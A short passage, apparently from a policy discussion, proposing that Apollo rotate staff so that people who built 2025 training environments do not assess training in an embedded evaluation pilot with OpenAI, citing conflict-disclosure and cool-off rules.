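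Rotation is easier, since it only requires assigning different staff. Apollo could keep anyone who built the 2025 training environments off the part of the embedded pilot that examines training. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which could naturally cover past work on a training method. The people Apollo excluded would be among those who know the method best, but they could still tell their colleagues where they expect it to fail.
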